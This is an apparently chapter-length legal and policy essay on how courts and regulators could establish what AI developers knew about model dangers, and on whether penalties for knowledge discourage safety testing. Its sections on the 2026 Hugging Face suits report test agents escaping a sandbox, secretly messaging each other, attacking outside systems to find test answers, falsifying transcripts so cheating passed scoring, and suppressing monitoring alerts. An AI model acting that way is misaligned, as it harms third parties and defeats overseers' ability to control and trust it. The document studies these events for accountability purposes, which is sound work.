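| Executive's public warning | That the executive took a general risk seriously | The executive's, and usually the company's |

A developer may store millions of transcripts that nobody has read. Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation in spring 2026 after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in a fatal shooting at Florida State University, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Those transcripts can show what ChatGPT wrote to the gunman. They can show what OpenAI knew before the shooting only if someone at the company had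 by then read them or received an alert from an automated monitor.

Committee minutes that don't mention a danger can be evidence both for and against directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the minutes contained no sign that the board had discussed them. This supported the directors' claim that they didn't know about the contamination, but it also suggested that the board had never set up a system for hearing about food safety, so the Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead.

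Staff objections are most useful as evidence when they are specific. Six months before the *Challenger* disaster, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the booster rockets, warned its vice-president of engineering in a memo that a failed seal could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". He identified the part, how it could fail and what would follow. A complaint that the company was taking too many risks would have proved much less about what the vice-president knew.

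Some messages look like confessions but fail to convince a jury. In 2016 Mark Forkner, a senior Boeing pilot, was flying a 737 MAX simulator when a flight-control system behaved alarmingly. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". After two crashes killed 346 people, prosecutors charged him with fraud. His lawyers argued that he was describing a faulty simulator, and that Boeing's engineers had not told him how the system had changed. The jury acquitted him in 2022 after less than two hours. Similarly, an AI evaluator who writes "it just built a working exploit" could be describing a bug in the grading software.

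A forecast recorded before a test supplies the starting probability needed to interpret the score. Suppose that, before the 40-task test described earlier, the head of evaluations writes that there is a 30% chance the model is dangerous, and that a safe model would solve about 30% of the tasks and a dangerous one 50%. The model then solves 18. By the head's own figures, the chance that it is dangerous is now 72%. The head may have had good reasons to believe in a lower figure, but would have to explain them. Without the forecast, the head could claim to have started at 5%, and the same score would then imply only a 24% chance.

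### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state has yet to prove these allegations.

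The complaint alleges that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Such general warnings would prove that the company knew these attacks were possible. But OpenAI would have issued them whether or not anyone there knew in July that test agents were escaping, so their likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1.

The complaint more specifically alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, and deliberately removed their safeguards for testing. OpenAI agrees that it switched safeguards off, which is good practice when measuring a model's full ability. But without them, the company was relying mainly on the test environment to protect outsiders. Its staff's knowledge of weaknesses in that environment therefore matters more than the company's general statements about AI.

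The best evidence on this comes from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. The agents had access to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and misused it to reach the internet and to leave each other messages.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed, by its own account | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report does not describe a response |
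| 27 June | On-call staff traced a suspicious network scan to agents in a hacking evaluation, who were using the message board and moving through the network | Advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaw |
| 7 July | | The company resumed its cyber evaluations |
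| 19–20 July | Staff investigated another alert and found evidence linking the agents to the attack, which had ended on 13 July | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" such signs. Ignoring a sign may be reckless, while missing it may only be negligent. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the company "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. More precisely, one team had seen it happen. The on-call staff identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI maintains that its existence was still not apparent in early July to the leaders responsible for incident response. A court would have to decide whether it could combine what these groups knew, and American courts disagree on that question.

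The restart on 7 July looks like the most damaging fact in OpenAI's account. Two days earlier, its responders had found a serious compromise of a system the agents depended on. They revoked the agents' credentials, which suggests that they suspected the agents. Within about a day of the restart, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI's best defence is that it had fixed the flaw it knew about and reported it to Artifactory's maker, and that the agents then found a different, previously unknown flaw. This defence is reasonable against a claim that OpenAI knew the rebuilt system was unsafe, but weaker against a negligence claim, because the agents had already found one unknown flaw in Artifactory and a careful company might have expected them to find another. To prove recklessness, a claimant would probably need to show that a decision-maker knew about the compromise, understood that the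 agents had caused it, and approved the restart anyway.

None of this would show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the agents' attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. An earlier suit comes closer to alleging that. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a public interest law nonprofit claims the company knew that hundreds of agents were "running amok without proper safeguards".

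### More than 80 losses of control

California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

Each of these incidents has two important dates: when it happened and when someone at OpenAI learned of it. If staff knew of 60 escapes before July, the company could hardly call another one a surprise. But after the attack, OpenAI searched the records of millions of past runs for misbehaviour. If it found most of the incidents that way, they prove that its monitoring was poor but are weak evidence of what it knew in July. Investigators would need a list with both dates, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about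 all the incidents it knows of.

The gap of more than 50 incidents between the two totals would be strong evidence that OpenAI misled the public if the company had presented the 27 incidents as everything it had found. The evidence would be much weaker if it had presented them as examples. OpenAI might also have counted incidents differently in the two places.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that Bonta also relies on two later announcements. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both announcements came too late to prove what OpenAI knew before the attack, but they are relevant to whether the danger continues, which a judge would consider before ordering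 the company to change its practices.

### How much knowledge California has to prove

The state could win part of its case without proving knowledge. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and courts can find a practice fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. Knowledge matters more to the size of the penalty, because the judge must consider how wilful the misconduct was. The maximum is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the maximum total would be $400,000. The total could be far higher if each misleading statement to a user counted separately.

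The public nuisance claim may require more. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors. The court required actual knowledge of the hazard, but it allowed the trial judge to infer that knowledge from circumstantial evidence, including what the industry knew at the time. It also rejected the argument that the companies had to know every way lead paint could hurt a child. Bonta could argue by analogy that OpenAI needed to know only that its agents might break out and attack outsiders, not that they might attack Hugging Face in particular. OpenAI could reply that the paint companies promoted a dangerous use of their product, whereas it was trying to keep its agents contained.

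OpenAI's public response has mostly been about what it did afterwards. In a statement quoted in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company points to its technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. It also objects that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". This objection helps rebut the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it is an awkward argument in a negligence case, because a reasonable laboratory would guard against a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

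### Suits based on executives' statements and internal warnings

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a suit that relies much more on executives' public statements. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and seeks court orders rather than damages. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

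These statements are good evidence of what Altman and Amodei thought about AI as a whole, but poor evidence about any particular model. Altman was speaking years before OpenAI released its first language model. Amodei's 25% covers everything that might go wrong with AI, so it is very different from an internal report of a 25% chance that one model would help novices make a pathogen. An executive could sincerely believe both that AI may end in catastrophe and that the company's next model is safe.

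The suit's more useful allegation is that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. The plaintiffs could support this claim about safeguards with the companies' own research. They also cite Anthropic's share prospectus, which warns that the harm from an AI catastrophe could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. A company's chief executive, senior finance officers and a majority of its directors must sign such a document, so they would struggle to deny knowing of the risk. But lawyers write these warnings broadly to protect the company from investors' claims, and a warning that something could happen is weak evidence that anyone expected it.

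Florida's suit, filed on 1 June, concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children. It alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company and suppressed internal warnings. If Florida can produce a warning that described a particular harm and show that Altman read it, it will have better evidence of knowledge than any public speech. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including strict liability, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida could therefore fail to prove what Altman knew and lose on fraud, but still win on the other counts.

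### Judging a decision after the disaster

The alerts of May and June look ominous partly because everyone now knows what followed. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured this effect in a 1995 experiment about a city that had to decide whether to pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter, when debris might cause a flood. The precaution was worthwhile if the chance of a flood was above 10%, the threshold Hand's formula gives when a precaution costs a tenth of the loss. Some participants considered the evidence in advance, as if at a planning hearing, while others considered the same evidence at a mock trial after a flood.

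Only 24% of the first group thought the city should take the precaution, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it. So more than half of the people who blamed the city would presumably have approved its decision beforehand. A third group was warned about hindsight and told to consider other ways events could have turned out, but 56% of them still found the city negligent.

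Later experiments found similar effects. Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne (1999) asked people about a railway's decision to keep running trains on a mountain line. About a third of those who weren't told of an accident thought the danger was great enough to stop the trains, while about two-thirds of those told of a derailment thought the railway had been reckless. This is a problem for the first view, because a recklessness standard is supposed to protect people who made an honest mistake. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan (2016) found hindsight bias in German judges' assessments of negligence. But in experiments with more than 900 American judges, Rachlinski, Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich (2011) found that knowing what police had found in a search made little difference to rulings on whether they had grounds for it. Judges may do better when they have a familiar legal standard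 and many precedents to follow, which a court judging AI evaluations would not have. This matters for California's suit, which a judge would probably decide without a jury.

Since warning people about hindsight bias seems to do little to reduce it, a court should look at the information the decision-makers had at the time, including false alarms. Suppose OpenAI's on-call staff dealt with 200 similar alerts in June and 199 were harmless. Letting the evaluation continue on 27 June might then have been a defensible mistake. It would be much harder to defend if the 27 June alert was the only one that month in which agents had been moving through the network on their own.

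### Preservation, privilege and redaction

All of this depends on the records surviving. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states told Altman to keep 11 categories of material, including everything about OpenAI's "discovery or awareness" of the attack and about any employee who knew of it. They wrote that earlier red flags, including an agent that had left instructions on how to escape OpenAI's controls, had put the company "on notice". Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

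American companies generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so OpenAI's duty probably began before the letter arrived. In federal court, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company if it destroyed them to keep them from the other side. In *Epic Games v. Google* (2023), Google employees' internal chats had disappeared after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting, and the judge told the jury it could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google. An AI developer whose evaluators discuss alarming results in disappearing chats risks a similar instruction.

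To check an evaluation result, an expert needs the log, the exact version of the model, and its tools, prompts and settings. OpenAI says it moved the affected research models into restricted storage, so experts may be able to test them again. Experts would need to check the logs more carefully, because agents falsified some of the transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, links the tampering to the agents' efforts to get the scoring software to accept cheating.

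Attorney–client privilege can keep some records from a claimant. It protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) the Supreme Court applied it to employees' answers to a company lawyer's questions. But the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. If an evaluator tells a lawyer that an agent reached the internet in May, the claimant cannot obtain the memo of that conversation but can question the evaluator under oath about what happened.

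OpenAI responded to the attack with help from outside counsel and experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security company CrowdStrike. Material that a company prepares because it expects litigation can be protected from disclosure. But in a case over a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report, even though the bank's lawyers had directed the investigation. The court reasoned that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. A developer that routinely investigates escapes might lose the protection in the same way, although the ruling does not bind California's courts.

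A judge can order a company to disclose redacted material confidentially, but redaction can still slow an investigation. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Those messages are unlikely to establish what staff told each other in May and June.

A legal duty to report incidents would also help establish when a company knew of a danger, but the existing duties did not cover this attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 requires developers to report escapes only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. According to The Next Web, Europe's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market, but an internal model did most of the hacking.

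### Whistleblowers and evaluators inside the companies

Employees can explain who read a document and what people said about it, which the document alone rarely shows. An anonymous OpenAI employee told *TIME* that "models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them", according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. The remark suggests that staff knew of earlier escapes and tried to prevent more, so both sides could cite it. An anonymous quotation would be weak evidence in court, but investigators could use it to find a witness.

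SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and to pass them to officers and directors at least quarterly. That requirement may help lawyers seeking punitive damages, because a warning sent through this channel should have reached the company's leaders within about three months.

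Since autumn 2026, some outsiders have also been able to see what developers know. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI helps set the scope of their work, can redact confidential information and can ask for delays.

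If one of these evaluators emails an executive to say that a test was too weak, the email shows when the warning was given and who received it. The evaluator can testify about it later and has less to lose than an employee would. The developer would also struggle to claim privilege over the warning unless its lawyers had hired the evaluator to help them give legal advice.

The value of such evidence depends on what the evaluators get to see. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days they spent at OpenAI after the attack. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they note. But they were investigating the agents, and OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July. The warnings of May, June and 5 July fell outside that period, so the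 investigation is much better evidence of what the agents did than of what OpenAI's staff knew. An evaluator present in May might have been able to fill that gap.

### Recording beliefs before the result is known

The most reliable way to establish what a developer believed is for its staff to write it down before they know the outcome. Medical research offers some evidence that this works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of heart disease treatments and found that 17 of the 30 published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their trials and main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 (8%) did. Other things had changed too, but registration probably made it harder to search the results for a favourable outcome and present it as the main one.

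For the 40-task test with a danger line of 50%, the evaluation team could write down its predictions and a decision rule like this before starting:

- *13 or fewer solved*: treat the model as below the line, unless the logs reveal faults or refusals. (13 is the highest score whose 95% interval excludes 50%.)
- *14 to 19*: run a larger test before release, or add the safeguards that a dangerous model would need.
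- *20 or more*: add those safeguards.

The team could give an outside evaluator a dated copy of its rule so that nobody could change the rule unnoticed. If executives then released a model that had solved 17 tasks, without a larger test or new safeguards, a claimant could show that they had broken the company's own rule. If the model had solved 12 tasks and later proved dangerous, the developer could show that it had set the rule before it saw the results.

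During the test, staff should log which version of the model they used, the hours they spent, the methods they tried and the score after each one. That record would show whether scores were still rising when they stopped. Anyone who disagrees with the conclusion should be able to add a signed explanation, and the summary for executives should include it in full. The person who approves the release should sign a statement giving the reasons, an estimate of the remaining risk and the results that would change the decision. That person would then find it very hard to deny having known about the risk, and a claimant would find it equally hard to show that the person had privately thought it was much higher.

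Current rules require only part of this:

| Practice | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions and decision rules | The developer's framework must describe its thresholds | Companies must define risk levels and estimate when a model will exceed the highest level reached so far |
| Elicitation effort | The law does not require a log | Companies must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results |
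| Dissent | Anonymous reports of serious danger must reach officers and directors | Companies must not retaliate against staff who raise concerns with the authorities |
| Reasons for release | The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments | Companies must tell the AI Office why they consider the risk acceptable, what would undermine that judgement and how they decided |
| Keeping records | Five years for the unredacted versions of published documents | At least ten years for key documentation |

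The European code comes closer to the full practice, particularly on the reasons for release, but companies choose whether to sign it. Neither set of rules requires a prediction before an individual test or a named executive's signature on the decision. California also requires public reports only when a model is released, so the internal model that did most of the hacking in July would not have needed one. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A summary sent in early July might have shown whether anyone senior at OpenAI had considered what its agents could do if they escaped.

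## Whether penalties for knowing discourage testing

A developer that followed all of these practices would give its opponents much more evidence of what it knew than one that skipped the tests. If the penalties for knowing about a danger are heavy enough, a company's lawyers may advise it to test less, which could make the public less safe.

### A simple model of the choice to test

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). An example with invented figures illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a new AI model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability. If it has the ability and the developer does nothing, it will cause $1 billion in harm. Safeguards that would prevent the harm cost $200 million, and a test that always reveals the ability costs $10 million.

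If the developer pays only for dangers it knew about, staying ignorant costs it nothing. Testing costs 10 and carries a 10% chance of having to buy the safeguards, for an average total of 30. A developer that cares only about money will therefore not test, and the public will bear an expected loss of 100 that the developer could have prevented for 30. The doctrine of wilful blindness would not help, because it requires a high probability of danger, far above 10%.

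Under strict liability, the untested model costs the developer 100 on average and testing still costs 30, so the developer tests. It also tests under a negligence rule that treats the failure to test as negligent in itself. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports that Shavell called this "complete" negligence and concluded that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about risks, while the effect of a negligence rule depends on its details.

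Real tests make mistakes. Suppose that this one misses 30% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 20% of safe ones. Under strict liability, the expected cost of testing is then

- 10 for the test itself;
- 0.10 × 0.70 × 200 = 14 for safeguards on dangerous models that the test catches;
- 0.90 × 0.20 × 200 = 36 for safeguards on safe models;
- 0.10 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 30 for harm from dangerous models that the test misses.

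The total is 90, so testing saves the developer only 10 and gives it almost no incentive to test. Under a negligence rule, a developer that tested adequately and acted on the result would not pay for the dangers it missed, so its cost would be 60.

| What the developer pays for | No test | Perfect test | Flawed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only dangers it knew about | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| Harm, if it failed to test or ignored the result | 100 | 30 | 60 |
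| All harm (strict liability) | 100 | 30 | 90 |

The flawed test reduces the total cost to everyone only from 100 to 90, so it is hardly worth running, and the weak incentive to run it under strict liability is not really a fault in the law. Negligence can lead companies to test too much, as Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued in another 1992 paper. In the example, a developer under the negligence rule would pay up to 50 for the flawed test, although the test is worth only 20 to society. For catastrophic risks, too much testing seems better than too little.

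If the harm were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the cheapest course without a perfect test would be to put safeguards on every model, which would cost 200. Relying on the flawed test would cost 360 in total, because it would miss some dangerous models. This is a good argument for OpenAI's precautionary approach to biology, where it has treated successive models as High without proof. It also means that a developer with a very dangerous product and poor tests should spend its money on safeguards and better tests rather than on more tests of the same kind.

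Negligence law ordinarily excuses a company for harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, which could weaken its incentive to look for dangers. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar 1997) argues for excusing only harms that were too expensive to foresee, which would give companies more reason to investigate unlikely ones. In the example, the developer could have discovered the danger with a perfect test for 10, so it would have no excuse under this rule.

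### How a heavy penalty can discourage testing under any rule

The figures so far assume that safeguards always work. Suppose instead that they stop only 80% of the harm, and that the developer is strictly liable and has a perfect test. If it tests, it expects to pay

10 + 0.10 × (200 + 200) = 50

where the second 200 is the harm that gets past the safeguards. Testing is still much cheaper than the 100 it would expect to pay without a test. But suppose that a jury would be angry to learn that the developer had known about the danger, and would add punitive damages that raised the payment to four times the harm. The expected cost of testing becomes

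10 + 0.10 × (200 + 800) = 110

and the developer does better not to test. So even a legal system that makes companies pay for unknown dangers can discourage testing if it adds a large enough penalty for known ones. Courts should not usually award punitive damages against a developer that took the danger seriously and installed good safeguards. The developer decides whether to test before it knows what a jury will do, however, and its lawyers may fear the worst.

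Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that an insured company may prefer not to learn its risk, even under strict liability. A test would reveal whether the company was safe or dangerous, and it may not be able to insure against a bad result. Paying an average premium without testing keeps its costs steadier. They also describe a policy that solves this problem, in which the insurer charges everyone the same premium and pays a rebate to companies that test and then take the extra precautions a dangerous activity needs. An insurer of AI developers could do something similar, though it would have to judge whether the tests were any good.

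### The effect of having to publish

A developer may also be reluctant to test because it would have to publish the result. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, they publish reassuring results and hide alarming ones. Customers are only somewhat suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, because it may not have tested.

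If companies must publish everything they learn, customers can make better use of the available information, but companies gather less of it, so this requirement can be better or worse overall than having no such requirement. In the simplest model of mandatory disclosure, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a test is worth half as much to the company as to society. The company would therefore refuse to spend 10 on a test worth 16 to society, because the test would be worth only 8 to the company.

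Polinsky and Shavell found that this problem remains under negligence but disappears under strict liability. Customers who expect full compensation do not care how risky the product is, so a bad test result no longer reduces the company's sales.

In this model, the customers are the people who might get hurt. Victims of an AI-assisted attack would mostly be strangers to the developer, and some customers want an AI system that is good at hacking. An AI developer therefore probably has less to fear from lost sales than a drug company does, and more to fear from regulators and juries. Still, the model points to a weakness in California's SB 53. The law makes large developers publish their findings but doesn't prescribe the tests, which gives them some reason to leave tests that might produce unwelcome results out of their frameworks, though they cannot quietly skip a test they have promised.

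### Experiments on chosen ignorance

In experiments, many people avoid awkward facts even when no law gives them a reason to. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Xi Jason Kuang, participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When they knew that taking the $6 would leave another person with $1 instead of $5, 74% took the $5. Other participants did not know whether taking the $6 would hurt or help the other person, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Of these, 44% chose without looking (Grossman and Hua, *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, 2025). When the $6 did hurt the other person, only 37% took the $5.

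*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) tested whether people avoided information because they could not be bothered to click. In its experiment with 54 students, those who had to choose without being sure of the consequences opened one of two folders whether or not they wanted the information, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. About half of this group still avoided the information, and generous choices fell from 78% to 22%.

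Larger reviews support the finding but show how much it varies. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that 40% avoided information that was easy to get, and that generous behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. In 14 studies that used versions of the original game, Grossman and Hua found rates of ignorance from 16% to 73%. They also warn that some participants may have been inattentive rather than evasive.

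These experiments cannot be used to predict how many AI developers would skip a test. The participants were individuals with a dollar at stake, and they seem to have been protecting their opinion of themselves. A company has lawyers, competitors and much more money involved, and it would need an expensive laboratory trial where the participants only had to click. The results apply best to an individual executive deciding whether to approve a trial that could delay a release. That executive may avoid learning the answer even if no lawyer suggests it.

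The most useful finding for AI is that defaults affect whether people stay ignorant. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that 45% of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the facts. The figure fell to 25% when they had to click either way, and to 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. A developer could make testing the default by scheduling follow-up tests automatically and requiring an executive to sign any cancellation. The effect might be smaller when a cancellation saves millions of dollars, but the signature would at least show who made the decision.

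### Evidence from environmental audits and patents

In the 1990s, industrial companies faced a problem similar to the AI developer's. If a company audited its own pollution and found violations, a regulator or a neighbour might use the audit report against it. More than 20 American states responded with laws that gave companies a privilege to keep audit reports out of court, immunity from penalties for violations they found and reported themselves, or both.

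The evidence for the privilege is weak. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, the larger companies that did not audit mostly saw no need to, and ranked worries about confidentiality among their least important reasons. More than 90% of the companies that did audit said they did so partly to find violations before government inspectors did. A 1998 study for the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that the state laws had led to more auditing.

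Reducing penalties seems to work better. More than half of the companies in the Price Waterhouse survey said that they would expand their audits in exchange for lower penalties, although saying so did not commit them to doing it. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) studied what companies did under a federal programme that cut penalties for self-reported violations. Facilities were more likely to report if they had immunity from prosecution, and also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them.

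This evidence comes from companies facing real legal risks, so it is more relevant than the experiments. However, a factory checks itself against written limits, and an inspector can often discover violations without the factory's help. An AI developer's results are ambiguous, and few regulators could run the same tests. The threat of discovery that made factories audit themselves is therefore weaker for AI developers, and leniency on its own might achieve less.

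Patent law is closer to a pure penalty for knowing. A company that infringes a patent must pay compensation whether or not it knew of the patent, but a court can triple the damages if the infringement was wilful. Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri argued in 2003 that this leads lawyers to tell engineers not to read patents. Companies gave the US Federal Trade Commission similar accounts at hearings before its 2003 report on patents. The fear of triple damages was understandable, because Kimberly Moore found that patent owners alleged wilful infringement in about 92% of the cases she studied.

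It is less clear how many engineers followed this advice. In Lisa Ouellette's 2012 survey of 211 nanotechnology researchers, 64% had read patents. This suggests that people keep reading patents when the information is useful to them. It does not disprove the argument, because the sample included university researchers, who have less to fear from a lawsuit.

The patent example shows that a penalty for knowing can affect the advice sophisticated companies receive, even when they are already strictly liable for compensation. But the example probably overstates how much such a penalty would discourage AI testing. An engineer can usually design a product without reading anyone's patents, and companies have no general duty to search for them. An AI developer needs to know what its model can do in order to sell it, and would risk a negligence claim if it did not test for serious dangers.

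### Are AI developers testing or saying less?

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) applied the argument to AI models whose outputs defame people, encourage suicide or help with crimes. Lemley is the law professor who had criticised the patent rule twenty years earlier. Developers reduce such outputs by having people review what a model produces and then training it to respond differently. Records of this work could prove that the company knew its model was capable of the harm. The paper warns that where liability requires recklessness or knowledge, a company might protect itself by not investigating what its model produces or why.

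Henderson and colleagues also give reasons why penalties for knowing may have only a limited effect on testing. Correcting a model is good evidence of reasonable care, which protects a company against negligence claims. Courts might also decide that general awareness of the problem counts as knowledge. A company would then gain little by avoiding details, since every developer knows that models sometimes produce harmful text. The same is true of dangerous capabilities. Training a model to refuse questions about pathogens shows that the developer thought it might otherwise help, but the leading developers have already said so publicly.

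Their paper is a legal argument and contains no data on whether companies had reduced their efforts. The October 2026 Axios column *Behind the Curtain* also has no such data. In it, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation", because the most honest companies create the most evidence that they foresaw the harm. They expected companies' chief lawyers to push for more cautious language.

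Lawsuits filed the next month gave those lawyers some support, because California and the four nonprofits used AI companies' own warnings against them. A lawyer who read these complaints could reasonably advise a chief executive to give fewer interviews about AI's catastrophic risks.

But candour can also help a defendant. VandeHei and Allen mention the argument that developers spoke often about the dangers and worked to reduce them, and OpenAI has already made a similar argument in response to California. A company that had said nothing about the dangers could not argue this. General warnings are also weak evidence of what anyone knew about a particular model, so a company gains less by suppressing them than its lawyers may think. It has more to gain by suppressing a specific, alarming test result, which is also the information the public most needs.

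Some evidence suggests that developers are testing or publishing less, but it has other explanations besides fear of penalties. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers for some models from months to days, and attributed the change to competitive pressure. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Fear of legal consequences might also help explain Anthropic's redactions to METR's evidence, although the company gave a different reason. If OpenAI kept quiet about most of its losses of control, as California alleges, legal fear and embarrassment are both plausible motives.

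Other evidence suggests that penalties for knowing do not discourage testing. OpenAI published a detailed account of its own missed warnings six weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when lawsuits were an obvious possibility. In October and November, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access than before. The system cards for recent models report many results that a claimant could use. This evidence does not show how much more the companies would have tested or published if their liability had not depended on what they knew.

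Developers have strong reasons to test even if they can be penalized for what they learn. Testing a model's hacking skill helps a company sell the model to security teams and avoid an attack by its own agents. Customers, insurers and governments may ask for results. If the company does not find a dangerous ability, outside researchers may find it soon after release, and the company will look careless as well as dangerous. Some staff joined AI companies because they worry about catastrophic risks, and they might resign or speak to journalists if executives stopped the tests.

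These reasons apply much less to some tests than to others. Few customers will pay more for a model because its developer spent six months testing whether it helps novices grow a virus. Outsiders are unlikely to repeat such a trial, because it is slow, expensive and hazardous. If penalties for knowing discourage any testing, they will probably discourage this kind, especially after a cheaper test has given an unclear result. The developer could still publish an impressive list of evaluations, so the public might never notice that this trial was missing.

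### Requiring tests, or making ignorance expensive

The simplest remedy is to make testing compulsory. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if a government could perfectly control how much information companies gathered, it should also make them disclose all of it, because disclosure could no longer discourage testing. In practice, regulators know too little to have that control. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but they don't require tests for a heavier rider or tests of how long the brake cables last. Similarly, a rule that required 300 virology questions would not cover the next useful test. The EU's AI Act avoids a fixed list by requiring evaluations that reflect the state of the art, but this leaves companies and regulators to argue about what that means.

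Another approach is to require safeguards unless the developer has good evidence that they are unnecessary. In the original example, a developer that did not test would then spend 200 on safeguards, whereas testing would cost it 30 with the perfect test or 60 with the flawed one. So it would test even if it never had to pay for dangers it did not know about. American drug law has worked similarly for decades. A trial may end a drug's prospects, but companies run trials anyway because they cannot sell a new drug without them.

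The weakness of this approach is that a developer would want a test its model was sure to pass. If a useless test cost 1 and never raised an alarm, it would be the cheapest option. Someone outside the company would therefore have to judge whether the elicitation was good enough to rule the danger out. But an unsure regulator could insist on the safeguards, which would at least give the developer a reason to remove the doubt.

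### Protecting companies that look for danger

Henderson and colleagues propose that a developer should not face greater liability because it tried in good faith to remove false speech. They take the idea from Section 230, an American internet law, part of which protects websites when they remove objectionable material. A court could apply the same principle to dangerous capabilities by not treating the decision to run a test, or to add a safeguard afterwards, as proof of guilt.

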